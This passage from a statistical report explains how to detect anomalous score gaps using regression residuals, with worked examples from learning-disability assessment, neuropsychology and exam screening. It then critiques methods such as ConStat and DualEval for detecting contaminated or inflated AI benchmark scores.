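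The two scores measure distance from different lines. *Module 36 Scaling II* (2025) contrasts a regression line with a scaling line, which matches each score on one test to the score with the same standing on the other. In standard units, the scaling line has a slope of 1 and the regression line a slope of r. A scaling line is useful for reporting two tests on a common scale, but it does not give a unit's expected score on the other test.

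Estimating means and standard deviations from a small sample creates a further problem. Rittmo and McIntosh describe a revised difference test that keeps the false alarm rate close to the intended 5% even with five reference cases, as long as the patient's two scores are not extreme. The false alarm rate starts to climb when both scores are more than two standard deviations from the mean in the same direction, even if there is no gap between them, and is nearly 35% at eight standard deviations.

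### Ability and achievement in schools

American schools have used both kinds of score to look for learning disabilities. A child whose school achievement is far below the level an IQ test suggests may qualify for special education. Here IQ is the predictor, like the flagged metric, and achievement is the companion.

*Effects of Discrepancy Models and Eligibility Decisions on Student Selection* (Payette, 1993) applied both methods to 344 students. Gaps from the simple difference correlated with IQ, as expected from the theory, but gaps from the regression method did not. More students met the criterion with the regression method. This would be expected if most of the students had below-average IQs, because the simple difference misses gaps among low scorers.

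The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Regression Formula for Calculating Significant Discrepancy Scores* predicts a child's achievement from IQ, using a correlation of 0.62 when the actual one is unknown. It treats the gap as significant if achievement is more than 1.75 residual standard deviations below the prediction. About 4% of children at any given IQ fall that far below.

Suppose a child has an IQ of 130, and both tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The calculation is:

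- expected achievement = 0.62 × (130 − 100) + 100 = 118.6
- residual standard deviation = 15 × √(1 − 0.62²) = 11.8
- cut-off = 118.6 − 1.75 × 11.8 = 98.0

The child therefore needs an achievement score of 98 or lower. With the same cut-off of 1.75, the simple difference method would require a score of 107 or lower. That method would select about 16% of children with an IQ of 130, but less than 1% of those with an IQ of 85.

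Under the Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Areas of impairment*, evaluators may now use the formula only for children who attend private schools or are educated at home, not for those in public schools, including charter schools. Wisconsin DPI, the state's education department, confirms in its *Forms Guide ER-2-C Documentation for Specific Learning Disability (SLD) Initial Evaluation* that the formula is optional even for private school and home-educated children. The department's late-2026 list of pending rule changes, *Administrative Rules*, includes none to the chapter that contains the formula.

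As well as a significant gap, the child must now normally have an achievement score at least 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, which is 81.25 or lower on this scale. A child with an IQ of 130 and an achievement score of 98 has a significant gap but fails this second requirement. At the default correlation, the second requirement is stricter for any child with an IQ above about 103.

The Wisconsin Administrative Code also lets the evaluation team treat a gap slightly below the 1.75 cut-off as significant if the child's performance is variable and the other achievement criteria are met. This is sensible, since a gap of 1.74 is hardly weaker evidence than one of 1.76.

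### Small reference samples

So far, we have treated the prediction line as known when computing the residual divergence score. An auditor with only a few reference units has to estimate the line, and errors in its slope matter most for extreme units. If the estimated slope is too high by 0.1, the prediction is too high by 0.1 at x = +1 and by 0.3 at x = +3.

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. John Crawford and David Howell recommended a standard error that allows for it in 1998. Crawford and Garthwaite, in *Using regression equations built from summary data in the neuropsychological assessment*, give the formula as

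standard error for a new case = s × √(1 + 1/N + (x − mean of x)² / ((N − 1) × variance of x))

Here N is the number of reference units and s is the standard deviation of their residuals. The three terms under the root represent the scatter of individual units, uncertainty about the average companion score and uncertainty about the slope. Suppose that 20 reference schools happen to give the example's slope of 0.56 and residual standard deviation of 0.83, with x in standard units. The standard error is then

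0.828 × √(1 + 0.05 + 9/19) = 0.828 × 1.234 = 1.02

Dividing the residual by this gives −1.684 / 1.02 = −1.65. Because s is also an estimate, Crawford and Garthwaite compare the result with a t distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. By this estimate, about 6% of honest schools at +3 would have a gap as large as the example's, rather than 2%.

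| Reference units | Standard error | t | Estimated share of honest units with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.02 | −1.65 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 0.91 | −1.85 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.87 | −1.94 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | −2.02 | 2.2% |
| Unlimited | 0.83 | −2.03 | 2.1% |

When an analyst calculates s from a published correlation, the formula √(1 − r²) slightly understates it in a small sample, so Crawford and Garthwaite multiply the result by √((N − 1)/(N − 2)). If the 20 schools' sample correlation were 0.5612 and both metrics had a sample standard deviation of 1, this correction would change t from −1.65 to −1.60.

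The one-tailed p value from the t test also estimates the share of the reference population with the same x that would have a larger gap in the same direction. A 2006 paper by Crawford and Garthwaite used this share to express how unusual a gap is, and gave confidence limits for it. In the example with 20 schools, the best estimate is 5.8%, but the 95% limits run from less than 0.1% to about a third, so the auditor cannot tell whether the gap is extraordinary or fairly common.

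The University of Aberdeen's *Regression programs*, a page of software for these methods, warns against the common shortcut of dividing the gap by s and looking up the result in a normal table. In simulations, the shortcut produced too many false positives and overstated how rare the gaps were.

These methods do not require the original data. The means, standard deviations, correlation and sample size are enough, and many studies publish all of them. If a study omits the correlation but reports a paired t test comparing the two means, Crawford and Garthwaite show how to recover it:

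r = (variance of x + variance of y − N × (difference in means / t)²) / (2 × SD of x × SD of y)

They also suggest checking the effect of rounding. A published correlation of 0.56 could be anything from 0.555 to 0.565, which would put the example's residual divergence score between −2.00 and −2.05.

The auditor should decide in advance whether high companion scores would count as a finding too. Someone interested only in low scores can use a one-tailed test, but must then ignore a surprisingly high score. Crawford and Garthwaite mention a compromise called a split-tailed test. For example, with a total false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor might allow 4% for low scores and 1% for high ones.

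### Several companions at once

If a school has average scores in science, reading, history and geography, those four scores are stronger evidence than one, but less than four times as strong, because the companion scores are related to each other.

Suppose that every pair of metrics, including the flagged one, has a correlation of 0.5612. The residual covariance matrix records how the companions' residuals vary together among honest units with the same x. Each entry on its diagonal is the variance of one companion's residual:

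1 − r² = 0.685

Each entry off the diagonal is the covariance of two residuals. It equals the correlation between the two companions minus the product of their correlations with the flagged metric:

0.5612 − 0.5612² = 0.246

The residuals therefore have a correlation of 0.246 / 0.685 = 0.36. A school that does worse in science than its mathematics score predicts also tends to do worse than predicted in reading.

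The variance of the average of four residuals is the sum of all 16 entries in the matrix divided by 16:

(4 × 0.685 + 12 × 0.246) / 16 = 0.356

The standard deviation of the average residual is 0.597. If all four companions are at 0, their average residual is −1.684, so the combined score is −1.684 / 0.597 = −2.82. About one honest school in 420 with x = +3 would score that low. An auditor who treated the residuals as independent would get −4.07 and think that only about one honest school in 40,000 would show this pattern.

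| Companions, all at 0 | Standard deviation of average residual | Combined score | Share of honest units this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | −2.03 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.68 | −2.47 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.60 | −2.82 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.54 | −3.13 | 0.09% |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | −3.39 | 0.03% |

Adding more companions soon makes little difference. Even with an unlimited number, the score could not fall below −3.39, because averaging does not remove the variation the residuals share.

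Averaging works well if the auditor expects all the companions to be low. The Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, is more general. It measures how far a set of scores is from its expected values, allowing for the correlations among the scores. If the scores are jointly normal, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per score. *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index* explains that this distribution gives the share of the population with a more unusual profile.

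An auditor needs a conditional version, which uses the residual covariance matrix to measure distance from the scores predicted by x. Schneider and Ji's (2024) *unusualprofile* software computes this distance. With one companion, the conditional distance is the absolute value of the residual divergence score.

The two methods can lead to very different conclusions. When all four companions are at 0, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.82² = 7.96. About 9% of honest schools at +3 would have a distance at least that large, but only 0.24% would have an average as low. The distance can be large for any kind of unusual profile, including those of schools far above their predictions or with a strange mixture of strengths.

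If two companions are 1.5 above their predictions and two are 1.5 below, the average residual is zero, so the combined score shows nothing unusual. But the squared distance is 20.5, which only about 0.04% of honest schools would exceed. An auditor with a specific suspicion should use the average, and one looking for any kind of anomaly should use the distance.

Other fields use the same idea. One method of diagnosing cognitive impairment in people with HIV compares a patient's whole set of test scores with a control group's. *Medicalising normality* notes that this avoids the problem of running many separate tests, but the share of patients classed as impaired may depend on the choice of control group. *Model-Based Person Fit Statistics Applied to the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale IV* proposes a related distance for the ten core parts of an intelligence test, to identify people whose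 scores don't fit the model psychologists use to interpret the test.

### The reliability of the residual

A residual contains measurement error from both metrics. The companion's error enters directly, and the flagged metric's error enters through the prediction. In the running example, the error variance of the residual is

0.30 + 0.5612² × 0.20 = 0.363

The total variance is 0.685, so the reliability of the gap is 1 − 0.363/0.685 = 0.47. This is much lower than the two metrics' reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, because subtracting the prediction removes much of what the true scores have in common but leaves most of the error.

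Simple differences have the same weakness. Caruso, Witkiewitz and colleagues (2001), in *The Frequency of Reliable Component Difference Scores for the Wechsler Intelligence Scale*, give a formula for their reliability:

(reliability of x + reliability of y − 2r) / (2 − 2r)

In the example, this is 0.378 / 0.878 = 0.43.

Caruso and colleagues also distinguish statistically significant gaps from abnormal ones. A gap is significant if measurement error alone would rarely produce it, and abnormal if few people have one as large. In their example, a child scores 100 and 80 on two parts of an intelligence test. The gap is significant at the 5% level, but 35.5% of children in the test's reference sample had a gap at least that large. In this report's running example, the errors give a simple difference a standard deviation of √(0.20 + 0.30) = 0.71. Any gap above 1.39 is therefore significant at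 the 5% level, but about 14% of honest schools have a gap that large.

The reliability of the residual depends on how closely the metrics are related. If the true scores in the example were perfectly correlated, the reliability would be only 0.06, because honest schools' residuals would be almost entirely error. Such a companion can still be a good choice, because honest schools' gaps would be mostly luck and tend to disappear when the measurement is repeated, making a gap that persists more informative.

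### Measuring the companion again

A school so far below its prediction has probably had some bad luck in science, so an honest one should do better on a repeat. With the roles of the two metrics reversed, the one-companion formula from earlier gives the school's own science score a weight of

(0.70 − 0.315) / (1 − 0.315) = 0.562

The score predicted from mathematics gets the remaining 0.438, so the expected repeat score is

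0.562 × 0 + 0.438 × 1.684 = +0.74

The auditor should not expect an honest school to return all the way to +1.68, because some of the original gap probably reflects a real difference between its mathematics and its science. An honest school with the original scores would average +0.74 on the repeat. With the mathematics score unchanged, that gives a residual divergence score of −1.14, so a score of −1.14 does not confirm that the school does worse in science than it should. About one such school in seven would score 0 or lower again.

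If the school repeated both tests, the gap should shrink further. Its expected mathematics score is +2.12, which predicts a science score of 0.5612 × 2.12 = +1.19. The expected science score is still +0.74, so the residual would be −0.45 and the residual divergence score about −0.55.

A repeat measurement is most useful when combined with the original. Averaging two science scores halves the companion's error variance from 0.30 to 0.15, which reduces the residual standard deviation to √(0.685 − 0.15) = 0.73. A second score of 0 strengthens the evidence only modestly. The combined residual divergence score is then −1.684 / 0.731 = −2.30, and about 1% of honest schools at +3 would score that low. If the second score is instead +0.74, the average is +0.37 and the combined score is −1.80, and about 4% would score that low.

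### Agreement between test batteries

When gaps are unreliable, two auditors using different tests will probably flag different units. Taylor, Miciak and colleagues studied this problem with simulated students in *Cognitive Discrepancy Models for Specific Learning Disabilities Identification*. They tested a method that identifies students with a low achievement score, a similarly low score on a related cognitive skill, and a significantly higher score on another cognitive skill.

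The simulation included 10,000 students for each of 72,738 combinations of correlations and reliabilities. The reliabilities ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. Each student took two sets of tests that differed only in the achievement test, and both achievement tests measured the same underlying ability.

The two sets classified 96% to 97% of students the same way, mostly because neither flagged them. Positive agreement, which is roughly the chance that a student flagged by one set is also flagged by the other, averaged only 0.42 to 0.45, depending on the achievement cut-off. In Taylor and colleagues' example of 1,000 students with below-average reading, both sets would flag 13 students, and just one of the two would flag another 29.

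A second simulation held the underlying correlations fixed and changed the reliabilities. With all tests at 0.95, positive agreement was 0.67 to 0.69, so even excellent tests disagree about many students near a cut-off. Lowering the reliability of just one achievement test to 0.85 reduced positive agreement to between 0.54 and 0.56.

These figures do not apply directly to the residual divergence score, because the method that Taylor and colleagues tested uses simple differences and requires several conditions at once, each of which can change with the choice of test. But flags based on the residual divergence score can also change with the choice of test. If honest schools with x = +3 took two parallel science tests and the auditor flagged scores below −1.96, only about 22% of the schools flagged on one test would be flagged on the other.

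This inconsistency is unfair when an agency has to decide which children receive support, but it can be useful to an auditor. All the flagged schools in this example are honest, so each flag is a false alarm. Requiring a low score on both tests reduces the false-alarm rate from 2.5% to about 0.6%. It also means the auditor will miss some schools whose gap has another cause.

### Choosing the metric after looking

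The calculations so far assume that the auditor chose the flagged metric and its companions before seeing the scores. In practice, an auditor may look through a school's results in ten subjects, notice the best one and ask why the others are lower. Every school has a best subject, so some gap is inevitable.

Suppose that all ten metrics have correlations of 0.5612 with each other. Each score then consists of a part common to all ten and a separate part with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5612) = 0.662. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The ten draws average zero overall, so the other nine average 1.54/9 = 0.17 below it. The expected gap between a school's best score and the mean of its other nine is

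0.662 × (1.54 + 0.17) = 1.13

This is the gap for an average honest school, with nothing unusual about it.

Using the regression prediction does not solve the problem. If the auditor treats each honest school's best subject as the flagged metric and averages the residuals of the other nine, the combined score has a mean of −1.26 instead of 0. About 17% of honest schools score below −1.96, rather than the 2.5% the auditor expects. The best subject always gives the lowest combined score of the ten possible choices, so picking it amounts to running ten tests and reporting only the lowest score.

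A similar problem occurs when the flagged metric is fixed but the auditor picks the companion. An honest school at +3 has about a 2% chance of scoring 0 or lower on any one companion. With nine companions, the chance that at least one is that low is about one in seven. The lowest of the nine averages +0.70, compared with +1.68 for a companion chosen in advance.

The simplest solution is to choose the metrics before seeing the scores. If that is no longer possible, the auditor can use the first set of scores to choose the metrics and a new set to test them. The new set must cover both the flagged metric and the companions, and its errors must be independent of the first set's. The prediction from the new flagged score then allows for regression to the mean, but real differences that influenced the choice will persist, so this test does not fully remove the effect of choosing.

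Another solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. If ten metrics could be flagged and the total rate is 2.5%, each test gets 0.25% and the cut-off moves from −1.96 to −2.81. This keeps the total rate at or below 2.5% even though the tests are related, but it makes real anomalies harder to detect.

Haberman (2008) used this correction in *Outliers in Assessments* to screen a four-section exam for processing errors. Haberman predicted each section score from the other three and left each candidate out of the calculation used to judge that candidate. A residual more than four standard deviations from zero would prompt a check for problems such as scanning errors or a section left blank by accident.

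If the section scores were jointly normal, at most about 0.025% of candidates should have such a residual in any section. Across four administrations of the exam, the actual share ranged from 0.34% to 0.47%. Of 31,001 candidates, 119 exceeded the limit, when the normal model allowed for about eight. Haberman had no access to the original answer sheets and could not determine the cause. An auditor with thousands of reference units can count how many have a gap as large as the flagged unit's instead of relying on the normal model.

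## Predicting the flagged metric from its companions

Haberman's check for processing errors predicted each section of an exam from the other sections. Many audits for gaming do something similar: they predict the suspicious score from its companions, and treat a flagged score far above the prediction as a warning sign. With one companion, the formulas are

expected flagged score = r × y

reverse residual score = (x − r × y) / √(1 − r²)

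The example school's science score of 0 predicts a mathematics score of 0. Its actual mathematics score is +3, so its reverse residual score is 3 / 0.828 = +3.62, and only about one honest school in 7,000 has a reverse residual that high. Its forward residual score, which predicts science from mathematics, was −2.03, and about one in 50 honest schools with a mathematics score of +3 has a forward residual that low. The 1-in-7,000 rate applies to all honest schools, while the 1-in-50 rate applies only to those that scored +3 in mathematics, the score that led the auditor to examine this school.

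### Selection on the outcome

Honest schools at +3 in mathematics average +1.68 in science. The reverse formula turns that into an expected mathematics score of only 0.5612 × 1.684 = 0.945. The average gap is therefore 3 − 0.945 = 2.055, and the average reverse residual score is 2.055 / 0.828 = +2.48. An auditor who flags every school above +1.96, expecting 2.5% false alarms, gets these results:

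| Flagged score, x | Average reverse residual score | Honest units flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02% |
| +1 | +0.83 | 2.2% |
| +2 | +1.66 | 29% |
| +3 | +2.48 | 82% |

In general, selecting units on the predictor leaves a regression unbiased, but selecting them on the outcome does not. A regression line gives the average outcome at each value of the predictor. An auditor who picks schools by their predictor score takes high and low outcomes alike, so the line still gives the right average. An auditor who picks schools with high outcomes takes mostly those above the line. Picking schools for their mathematics scores therefore doesn't bias the forward prediction, where mathematics is the predictor, but it does bias the reverse prediction, where mathematics is the outcome.

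The rule also applies to the schools used to fit the line. If a league table lists only the top half of schools in mathematics, the slope for predicting science from mathematics stays at 0.56, as it did under range restriction, but the slope for predicting mathematics from science falls to 0.26.

An auditor can correct the reverse score for selection by comparing it with its distribution among honest schools with the same x. At x = +3, that distribution has a mean of 2.48 and a standard deviation of 0.56, so the example school is (3.62 − 2.48) / 0.56 = 2.03 standard deviations above the mean. This is the forward residual score with its sign reversed, so the two directions give the same result after the correction.

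Retesting the flagged metric removes only part of the bias. Honest schools that first scored +3 average +2.4 on a parallel mathematics test, which lowers their average reverse residual score from 2.48 to 1.76. The rest of the bias comes from real differences between the schools' performance in mathematics and in science.

The reverse score works better when an auditor screens every school rather than only those with high scores. If a school raises its mathematics score by two standard deviations through gaming, its reverse score rises by 2.42, while its forward score falls by 1.36. With a total false-alarm rate of 2.5%, the reverse score would flag 68% of such schools and the forward score 27%. But most of the reverse score's false alarms would be schools that are honestly good at mathematics, so a flag is weak evidence that a top school gamed its score.

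Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, describe a related mistake in auditing AI models. They trained a model on the published wording of 100 mathematics questions to see how much of the benefit carried over to unseen reworded versions. The model newly solved 25 of these leaked questions, and its accuracy on the reworded versions of those 25 rose by 40 percentage points. But it also newly solved 12 of 100 questions that they had not leaked, and its accuracy on the reworded versions of those 12 rose by 25 points. Questions that improve in one version tend to improve in related versions even without a leak.

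They avoided the problem by comparing all the leaked questions with all the others, regardless of how the model answered them. Accuracy on reworded versions rose by 8.5 points for the leaked questions and fell by 9 points for the others, a difference of 17.5 points.

Ordinary tests of predictive accuracy do not reveal this bias. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid a random half of each AI model's known benchmark scores and predicted them from the rest. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the actual score. Because the hidden scores were chosen at random, these errors describe typical scores, whereas a score that an auditor picked for being unusually high is more likely to lie above its prediction.

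### Matching percentiles

Quantile matching, another way to link two metrics, predicts that a unit will have the same percentile on both. A score of +3 is at about the 99.87th percentile of a normal distribution, so the predicted companion score is also +3. This method does not account for regression to the mean, so honest units at +3 have companion scores that are 1.32 below the prediction on average.

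When both metrics are normal, matching is equivalent to the simple difference score, with the same false-alarm rate of 26% at +3. This is much worse than the forward prediction but much better than the reverse one:

| Method | Average gap for honest units at +3 | Honest units flagged at +3 | Score of the example school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict companion from flagged metric | 0 | 2.5% | −2.03 |
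| Match percentiles | 1.32 | 26% | −3.20 |
| Predict flagged metric from companion | 2.06 | 82% | +3.62 |

Matching falls in between because its line lies between the two regression lines. In *Should Linking Replace Regression When Mapping from Profile-Based Measures to Preference-Based Measures?*, Fayers and Hays (2014) note that the regression lines are about 20 degrees apart at a correlation of 0.70, with the matching line roughly midway. As the correlation falls, the regression lines move further apart, but the matching line stays where it is.

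Matching is still the right method for putting two tests on a common scale. Fayers and Hays imagine an examining body that randomly assigns students to one of two exams. A student in the top 5% on the first exam should also be in the top 5% after conversion to the second exam's scale. Regression would pull that student's converted score toward the average, which would be unfair to strong students assigned the first exam.

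In health research, analysts convert answers from one quality-of-life questionnaire to the scale of another. If they use regression and the two questionnaires correlate at 0.7, the converted scores have only about half the variance of real ones. Confidence intervals based on the converted scores are then 70% of their proper width, which makes a trial look more precise than it is.

Ho (2012), in *Off Track*, distinguishes a score that corresponds with another from one that predicts it. Suppose a school system has a later pass mark at the 80th percentile, or +0.84, and wants a matching pass mark in an early grade. The corresponding early mark is also +0.84. But if the correlation between the tests is 0.6, the early score that predicts +0.84 is 0.84 / 0.6 = +1.40, around the 92nd percentile. Ho accepts that +1.40 is the accurate prediction but argues against using it as a standard, because a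 weaker correlation would make it stricter even if the system's expectations of pupils hadn't changed.

An auditor needs an accurate prediction, and the choice of method can affect accuracy even when the metrics are highly correlated. Moses (2014), in *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty Reductions in Scaling Functions*, compared methods on two versions of a reading test and two versions of a mathematics test, with correlations of about 0.8. Compared with predicting the average, regression reduced the typical error by 43% for reading and 39% for mathematics, while matching reduced it by 41% and 35%.

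These averages don't show the error from matching at extreme scores. With a correlation of 0.80, honest units at +3 average +2.4 on the companion, 0.6 below the matching prediction of +3. Matching therefore makes the average honest unit at +3 look one residual standard deviation (also 0.6) too low.

### How ConStat works

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned quantile matching into a test for contaminated AI benchmarks. They define contamination by its effect, as benchmark performance that does not generalize, whatever the cause. Their method compares a model's score on the suspicious benchmark with its score on a companion, and there are three kinds of companion:

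- the same questions in different words
- new questions of the same kind, written by an AI model
- a different benchmark for the same task

Raw scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable, because one may be harder. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis of ConStat's data in which uncontaminated models scored about 21 points higher on the original questions of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, than on reworded ones. ConStat estimates the difference in difficulty from reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues chose 20 models from well-known developers and added an imaginary one that guesses at random, which anchors the low end of the curve.

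The next step is to sort the reference models' scores on each benchmark separately. ConStat pairs the lowest score on the companion with the lowest on the suspicious benchmark, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, even when the scores in a pair belong to different models. Three invented models show the effect:

| Model | Companion score | Score on suspicious benchmark | Partner after sorting |
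|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 65 |

The best-fitting straight line rises by half a point for every point on the companion before sorting, and by a full point after sorting. For a model that scores 70 on the companion, the line predicts a score on the suspicious benchmark of 65 before sorting and 75 after.

Sorting each benchmark's scores separately discards the information about which scores came from the same model. If the model names on one benchmark were shuffled, making the two sets of scores unrelated, the sorted pairs would be the same. The curve therefore cannot show whether the companion is a good predictor.

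ConStat then fits a smoothing spline, a flexible curve with a penalty for sharp bends, to the sorted pairs. The expected score on the suspicious benchmark is the curve's height at the tested model's companion score. In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the companion, which corresponds to an expected score of 37%. It actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

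The last step is a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of the reference models and the questions. If the estimated inflation is above zero in nearly all of them, the p-value is low. For the model in the illustration, it is 0.01%.

The bootstrap behind this p-value accounts for uncertainty in the curve and in the scores, but not for honest models' real differences between the two benchmarks, so the p-value doesn't measure how rare a residual is among honest models. With unlimited questions and reference models, any honest model slightly above the curve would get a p-value near zero. Caruso and colleagues drew the same distinction between significant and abnormal gaps for intelligence tests. ConStat users can test for inflation above a chosen threshold, but the published results use a threshold of zero.

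### ConStat's results

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had contaminated themselves. They trained copies of two small models, Llama-2-Instruct-7b and Phi-2, on half of the questions from one of four benchmarks, varying the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and other settings. They used the other half to measure the actual inflation. Of the 70 trained models, they excluded nine whose training ended at a sudden rise in error, leaving 61.

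ConStat detected 89% of the 46 models trained on the original wording when it used reworded questions for comparison. With new questions, it detected 98% of all 61 models, 15 of which were trained on reworded versions. The best rival method detected 85% and 71%, respectively, even though the researchers tuned it on questions they knew to be clean. ConStat's estimates also closely followed the true inflation, with an R² of 0.94.

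These are strong results for detecting inflation, but all 61 models were contaminated, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. The researchers also chose the models by how they had trained them, whereas an auditor typically starts from a high score.

A check of the 20 reference models gives more evidence about false alarms. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each model against the others, correcting for the number of tests. They found no inflation using reworded questions. New questions gave five significant results, with estimated inflation of 3 to 8 points, and different benchmarks gave six, with 4 to 39 points. The largest estimate was for Phi-2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the MathQA benchmark as the companion. They suspect this was a false alarm that arose because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their version of MathQA requires an immediate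 choice of answer.

They also examined the three highest-ranked models with 7 billion parameters as of May 2024 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models.

| Benchmark | Inflation against new questions | Inflation against a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 to 8 points | 29 to 30 points |
| ARC (science) | −1 to 0 points | 22 points |
| HellaSwag | −3 points | 12 to 13 points |

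All the estimates in the last column and the GSM8K estimates in the middle column are significant. The estimates against reworded GSM8K questions were only 0 to 2 points and not significant, which gives little support to the idea that the models had memorized the exact wording.

Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that "a model selection bias" could have caused the inflation, because the leaderboard has thousands of models. Many developers also merge existing models and choose the settings that give the best benchmark scores. Such inflation still counts as contamination under their definition, since the high score does not generalize.

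But choosing the top three models for an audit creates a positive gap even if no developer has tuned a model to the benchmark. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of about 74.5% has a standard error of 1.2 points. Among 3,000 equally capable models with independent errors, the luckiest would score about 3.5 × 1.2 = 4.2 points too high. That is less than the estimated 7 to 8 points, but above the lower confidence limits of about 3 points. Luck should have less effect on a ranking that averages several benchmarks, while real differences between models would add to the gap. The GSM8K result is suggestive, but the larger gaps against different benchmarks are harder to interpret. An auditor would need to know how large such gaps usually are among models that have equally high scores but were not tuned to the benchmark.

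### Matching or regression

Dekoninck and colleagues defend sorting with a simulation. They compared ConStat with a version that fits the curve to each reference model's actual pair of scores, which makes it a reverse regression. Each simulated model has a quality on each benchmark, and its chance of answering a question correctly depends on that quality and the question's difficulty. The tested model is uncontaminated, with a quality of exactly 1 on both benchmarks. They ran each scenario 1,000 times, with 20 reference models and 1,000 questions per benchmark.

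In the noise scenario, the reference models' qualities averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 made each model slightly better on one benchmark than on the other. The unsorted version produced far too many low p-values, while ConStat's p-values were close to correct. The researchers conclude that nobody should use the unsorted version in practice.

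A simplified calculation shows why it failed. Suppose the noise affects each benchmark independently, and ignore the extra error from having only 1,000 questions. The correlation between the reference models' two qualities is then

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.80

The tested model's companion quality of 1 is 0.2 above average. The reverse regression shrinks this difference, as if part of it were luck, and predicts a quality of 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.96 on the suspicious benchmark. The actual quality is 1, so the model appears to have gained 0.04 by cheating. Matching correctly predicts 1.

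This result depends on how the simulation creates the tested model. The simulation gives it the same quality on both benchmarks, although the reference models' qualities differ. If the tested model instead came from the same noisy population, the result would depend on how the auditor chose it. The table gives the average apparent inflation for an honest model, which for the forward prediction is the shortfall on the companion.

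| Honest model under test | Reverse regression | Matching | Forward prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality fixed at 1 on both | +0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |
| From the population, chosen at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the population, chosen for a companion quality of 1 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| From the population, chosen for a flagged quality of 1 | +0.07 | +0.04 | 0 |

Dekoninck and colleagues are right about the first row, and they correctly prefer matching to reverse regression for a model chosen for its high score. The last row usually applies to an audit of a top-ranked model. In that case, matching still overstates the inflation and the forward prediction is correct. ConStat's simulations did not include a forward prediction.

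The size of the error depends on the companion. Two versions of the same questions should measure almost the same thing. In a pool of very different models, each version might have a reliability of 0.97, as in the programming test by Zhou and colleagues. The observed correlation would then also be about 0.97, and an honest model at +3 would fall short of a matching score by only 0.09. With different benchmarks and Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73, the shortfall would be 0.81. Expecting matching scores is therefore reasonable for reworded questions and a varied pool, but much less so for different benchmarks, which produced the largest gaps for the leaderboard models.

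Using only reworded questions as companions would make the statistics easier but miss some of the cheating. In one of ConStat's experiments, the researchers trained Llama-2 on reworded GSM8K questions, which raised its score by 50 points. Comparing that score with its score on another set of reworded questions showed no inflation, because the training had raised both. Comparing it with its score on new questions gave an estimated inflation of 56 points. An auditor therefore needs companions whose scores the leak has not also raised, and should use the forward prediction to allow for their weaker correlation with the flagged metric.

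### DualEval and single answers

The same reasoning applies to individual answers. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for answers that are surprisingly good given everything else known about the model and the question. It tested 18 leading models on coding, mathematics, specialist knowledge and everyday requests. Some questions had a correct answer; for the rest, which were open-ended requests from users, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the responses.

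DualEval gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty and a sharpness, which is how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. For questions with a correct answer,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−sharpness × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If the question's sharpness is 2, a model one unit below the difficulty has a 12% chance. DualEval estimates all these values together, so each prediction depends on the model's results on other questions and other models' results on the same question.

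The residual is the result, 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the chance of success p, divided by its standard deviation:

residual = (result − p) / √(p × (1 − p))

A correct answer at p = 0.12 has a residual of about +2.7. GPT-4.1, which ranked 16th of the 18 models in mathematics, gave one of the most surprising answers. It correctly continued the sequence 2, 11, 23, 51, 119, although DualEval estimated its chance of success at only 4%, so the residual was +4.8. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen the puzzle before, but they describe such cases as candidates for investigation, not verified contamination.

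A residual of +4.8 is much less remarkable here than in a normal distribution, where fewer than one value in a million is that high. If the 4% chance of success is accurate, one in 25 such attempts succeeds. The coding questions with correct answers produced 5,400 results on their own, so searching for the largest residuals again selects on the outcome and will find many honest successes. The sequence puzzle also offered four options, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right, which DualEval's formula does not account for.

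To test the method, Li and colleagues added artificial contamination. They marked weak models' wrong answers to hard questions as correct, at rates of 0.5% to 5%. For open-ended requests, they added two standard deviations to the scores of responses taken from the lowest-scoring 30%. They then measured how well the residuals separated the altered results from the rest, using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered result has a higher residual than a randomly chosen unaltered one.

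When the abilities and difficulties came from the original data, the AUROC was above 0.995 for questions with a correct answer and 0.93 to 0.98 for open-ended requests. Even at an AUROC of 0.995, about 27 unaltered results among 5,400 would rank above the average altered one. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers altered the results to which the formula assigns the lowest probability. Real leaks would also include questions that a model had a good chance of answering anyway, and those successes would have small residuals.

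Detection weakened but remained better than chance when Li and colleagues estimated model abilities and question difficulties from the altered data. False successes make weak models seem more able and hard questions seem easier, so the successes look less surprising. The researchers therefore recommend keeping clean records of earlier results and comparing new submissions with them.

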